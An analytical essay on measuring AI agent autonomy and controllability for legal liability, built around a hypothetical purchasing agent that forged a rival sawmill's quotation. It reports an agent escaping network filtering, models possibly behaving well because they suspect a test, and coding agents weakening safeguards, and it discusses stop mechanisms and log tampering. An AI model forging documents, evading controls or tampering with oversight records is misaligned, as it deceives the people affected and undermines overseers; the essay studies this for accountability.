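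Time horizons measure what a model can do, whether or not anyone lets it. A dishonest buyer might need half an hour to forge a quotation on a copied letterhead, and leading models passed that time horizon some time ago. METR estimated the horizon of an older OpenAI coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 2 hours 42 minutes. So a longer horizon would not have shown that Pryce's agent was more likely to forge. These horizons are also based on a 50% success rate, which makes them a poor guide to something that might happen once in several thousand emails.

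The figures are less exact than they look. METR's range for that older model ran from 75 to 350 minutes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent however he analysed the data, but that the horizons were less certain. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people differ, each horizon would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A forty-hour horizon could then be 17 hours or 92 hours.

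The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks taking 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

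Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's own account of its time horizon update, that these capabilities are getting harder to measure, partly because much valuable work has no answer that a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

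There is probably no figure for Ostler's product either. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers leading public models, and METR says it lacks the capacity to measure all of those. Independence is also a problem, since METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team before publishing its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

### Work finished without help

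OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is closer to what a court would want, because it covers work that people actually delegated. OpenAI estimated how often its agents finished tasks for its own researchers without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026).

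OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which jobs they gave the agents. If they learned which jobs agents do badly and stopped delegating them, the percentage would go up even if the agents had not improved. The results also depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October the agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs models for users. An average across all of OpenAI's research tasks therefore can't be used to predict how well an agent would buy oak. Ostler could produce a better figure by counting how often a buyer had to intervene in its logs of 500 customers.

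Even a good figure of this kind would leave out Garside's complaint. By the usual definition, the agent that forged the quotation completed its task unaided, because it got the discount.

### What is left for the person to do

SAE International's scale for driving automation starts from what the driver has to do. At level 2, she has to watch the road all the time. At level 3, she may look away but must take over when the car alerts her. At level 4, she does not have to take over as long as the car stays within the conditions it was built for.

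The purchasing agent would fit a similar scale. Hatch could write the emails with the agent's help, approve each draft, answer the agent's questions, read a weekly summary, or leave it alone. The agent was at the most autonomous end, because Pryce had set it up to send email without approval and Hatch was not reading the messages. Two examiners who looked at the settings would easily agree on that.

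However, one deployment can sit at several points on such a scale. The agent might have needed Hatch's signature to place an order but been free to send suppliers any message, including the forgery. A single grade for the whole system would hide this difference, so an examiner should grade each kind of action separately.

The grade also describes the deployment more than the model. If another of Ostler's customers requires approval for every message, that customer and Pryce run the same software at different levels of autonomy. A certificate that Ostler obtained for its product would be accurate for one of them and badly wrong for the other. Pryce could also change its settings with a click the morning after the forgery, so an examiner needs a dated history of the settings, not just the current ones.

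### Approvals that nobody reads

If liability or regulation depended on the person's role, firms would have a reason to add an approval button and call the result human oversight. Hatch provides no real oversight by clicking the button without reading, and no one could detect this from the settings alone.

Logged timings would help show whether Hatch reads the emails she approves. At two minutes each, 300 emails would take her ten hours a year, but at a typical four seconds they would take about twenty minutes. The number of rejections would also help. Suppose that one email in fifty contains something a careful reader would send back. She should then reject about six a year, and the chance that none of the 300 deserved rejection would be 0.98³⁰⁰, or roughly 1 in 430. A year without a rejection would not prove that she wasn't reading, since the agent might write unusually good emails, but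 Pryce would need to explain it.

A firm could cheat both checks with a script that waits two minutes and rejects an email now and then. It is harder to cheat a test in which somebody plants false quotations among the real ones and counts how many Hatch catches. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by occasionally showing them an X-ray image of a weapon that isn't in the bag.

A regulator could also ask about workload. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Nobody can read three days of somebody else's work every day and also do their own, so a claim that the researchers supervise every step could not be true. This does not make them careless, because they may check results instead of steps.

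### Thirty-five seconds

For stopping a system, the natural measure is time. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the jobs on the company's research computers and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how it works:

1. A monitoring system, which includes models that check the reasoning and actions of the model in training, sends Control Room the identifier of a job that has to stop.
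2. The next time that job asks to run the model, the software that runs it checks whether the job still has permission.
3. The software refuses, and the job can produce nothing more.

The worst case is 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions for a short time and may not notice at once that one has gone. If Control Room fails, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request until Control Room is working again.

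An outsider could check such a figure with a stopwatch, which makes it one of the more verifiable claims in this field. But the clock starts only when someone, or some monitoring program, has decided to stop the job. What a victim cares about is longer:

time exposed = time to notice + time to decide + time to halt

An incident on 20 September 2026, before OpenAI announced Control Room, shows that controls can look good on paper and still fail in practice. An agent in a training environment found a gap in the network filtering and sent questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that staff ended the run by hand about two and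 a half hours after the alert.

A stop mechanism therefore needs regular drills. Two days before the incident, California's governor signed an executive order directing officials to advance a kill switch for the most advanced models and to check regularly that it works. Experts cited by Stan doubt that a switch would be enough, because large models run in data centres around the world, some of which the developer may not control.

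OpenAI's 35-second figure covers research jobs. The models it serves to customers run on a separate, more centralised architecture, which the company says already has its own means of shutdown. So the figure would not be evidence about a product like Ostler's, even if Ostler had built it on an OpenAI model.

How quickly an agent can be stopped matters in an attack that goes on for days, as the one on Hugging Face did. It would have mattered little to Garside, because an email takes a second to send and nobody can stop it afterwards. Limiting what the agent can send protects much better against harms of that kind than stopping it quickly.

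### Five scores and an average

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose an overall grade called the Functional Intentionality Test. By "intentionality" they mean something close to functional intent. In their view developers largely decide how much of it a system has, by choosing how much it remembers, how far ahead it plans and which tools it may use. Examiners give the system 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions:

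- purpose, which means that its behaviour stays organised around a stable objective;
- foresight, which means that it anticipates later consequences;
- volition, which means that it starts actions nobody prompted;
- temporal commitment, or persistence, which means that it keeps to a plan over time and through interruptions;
- coherence, which means that its steps and explanations fit its goal.

The score is the unweighted average of the five. An average below 1 is level 0, and levels 1 to 4 begin at 1, 2, 3 and 3.6. Oversight should grow with the level, and Chiappetta and Mahari advise against letting systems reach the top levels by default. They suggest keeping a system at level 1 or 2, for example, depending on the context.

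Suppose an examiner scores the purchasing agent as in the first row below.

| Version | Purpose | Foresight | Volition | Persistence | Coherence | Average | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As Pryce used it | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3.0 | 3 |
| With less memory | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| As Pryce used it, but with no foresight | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.4 | 2 |

In the second row, Ostler has reduced what the agent remembers between negotiations, a remedy Chiappetta and Mahari recommend for excessive persistence. The agent drops to level 2 and would need less supervision. But the change might not have helped Garside, because the agent could have met both refusals and forged the quotation within a single negotiation.

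The third row shows what is wrong with equal weights. An agent that pursues its goal stubbornly, acts on its own initiative and anticipates none of the consequences seems like the last one to leave unsupervised, yet it comes out a level below the version that can foresee trouble. Foresight is also dangerous, since an agent needs some of it to deceive anyone, as in the forgery. High and low foresight therefore call for different safeguards, and an average cannot show which ones an agent needs.

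Chiappetta and Mahari partly recognise this. They also advise designers to act on individual dimensions, for instance by limiting long-running or self-started actions when a system scores high on persistence and volition but low on foresight. A regulator using their test would do better to consider the five scores separately and ignore the average.

The cut-offs also make the levels sensitive to small differences in scoring. Examiners give whole numbers, so level 3 covers only totals of 15, 16 and 17 out of 20. The agent in the first row has 15, so a second examiner who took one point off any dimension would put it in level 2. Nobody knows how often two examiners would differ by a point. Chiappetta and Mahari say that the test is a proposal and not a validated benchmark, that the reliability of human scoring is unresolved, and that a system might show one pattern during the test and another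 at work.

### Systems that suspect a test

The last of those problems affects nearly every test of conduct, because models sometimes say they suspect they are being tested. Some models in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, for example, indicated in their answers that the scenario looked like a test.

A model that suspects it is being tested will not necessarily behave differently, but an examiner who sees only good behaviour can no longer assume that it would continue at work. Bad behaviour is still good evidence, since a model that misbehaves when it suspects a test would presumably misbehave elsewhere too. Ostler's clean testing record is weaker evidence, because the simulated suppliers may have looked simulated.

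Some evidence of controllability suffers more than the rest. A test of whether an agent obeys an instruction to stop is only as good as the assumption that the agent behaves the same way outside the test. Control Room does not depend on obedience, because it refuses to run the model. A block on attaching other firms' letterheads would also work regardless of what the agent suspected.

Even so, tests of such barriers can miss gaps. The agent that got online in September did so through a gap in a barrier. Testers find gaps by letting an agent look for them, and an agent that suspected a test might leave a gap alone. Monitoring is even more vulnerable to this behavior because it depends on noticing suspicious conduct.

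### Would two examiners agree?

Whether measures of autonomy and controllability are better than tests for emotion, self-interest and theory of mind depends on whether two independent examiners would reach the same answer, whether the firm could fake the result, and whether any record would exist after a harm.

| What the examiners look for | Would they agree? | Could a firm fake it? | Record after a harm |
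|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | On the score, less on what it means | Yes, by training | None, unless someone kept the same version to test |
| Emotion | No | Yes, in either direction | The agent's words, but usually not its internal activity |
| Self-interest | On the conduct, less on the motive | Yes, by training | The conduct |
| Time horizon | Within a wide range | Understating it may be possible | None, unless someone kept the same version to test |
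| Permissions and settings | Yes | Not easily, if an outsider holds the history | Yes, with dates |
| Genuine approval | Often, from timings and planted errors | Yes, with some effort | Partly |
| Time to halt | Yes, once they agree when the clock starts | A rehearsed drill would flatter the firm | Yes, if somebody tried to stop it |
| Functional Intentionality Test | Nobody knows | Probably | The log, which examiners could score afterwards |

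Measures of autonomy are not, as a group, better than tests of a system's mind. An overall grade for how intentional or independent a system is has most of the weaknesses of a test for theory of mind, and Timaite and Castelle's complaint that autonomy is in the eye of the observer applies to it fairly well. A time horizon is a sound scientific measure, but of the wrong thing. Only the mundane facts are clearly better: what the agent could do without asking, who could see it, how long an approver spent, and what happened when somebody tried to stop it.

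This is partly because these are facts about people and computer systems other than the model. Retraining the agent cannot change whether Pryce had switched off approvals in June. A firm could still falsify the records, but that would be ordinary forgery, which courts know how to deal with.

### What Ostler's log can prove

Suppose the log shows Garside's second refusal at 10.31, a new document on the rival sawmill's letterhead at 10.33 and the email to Garside at 10.34. It shows no request for approval, and no sign that Hatch opened the conversation until the following week. Two examiners would agree on all of this. They would also agree that the agent made up the rival's price, provided the log includes everything the agent had received from suppliers.

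They might well disagree about whether anyone could have predicted the forgery. The best evidence would be other customers' logs, which only Ostler has. If the agent had invented prices for eleven of the other 499 customers and nobody had checked, Ostler would find it hard to call the forgery a surprise. A court should ask for those logs before asking an expert what the agent was thinking.

The log may also omit facts about the people. Ostler might have delivered the agent with approvals switched off, or Hatch might have switched them off because they annoyed her, and the difference affects how the two firms share the blame. A history of settings with names and dates would settle this, but a log of messages would not. Blycha and colleagues make a related point about the technical standards through which agents identify themselves. These standards can establish that an agent exists and had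 technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it that authority. The agent's access to Pryce's mailbox shows that the software let it write in the firm's name, but Hatch may not have been entitled to allow that.

Their remedy is to register every AI agent to an identified person or company, and to check its actions against the applicable legal rules as it performs them. But they also believe that agents are already running inside most organisations without approval, often without the directors' knowledge. Perhaps nobody at such a firm has thought about registering an agent or keeping a log.

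A last difficulty is that Ostler, which holds the log, is one of the parties Garside might sue. The agent might also tamper with the log. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour, so an agent should not be able to edit the record of its own conduct. Ostler could send each entry to Pryce and to an independent custodian as the agent produces it, which would cost very little. A legislature could require this, and could tell courts to presume that any records a firm cannot produce would have counted against it.

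Without the log, Garside would still have its own copy of the email. The copy would prove that a false quotation came from Pryce's address at 10.34, but not whether Hatch or the software wrote it.
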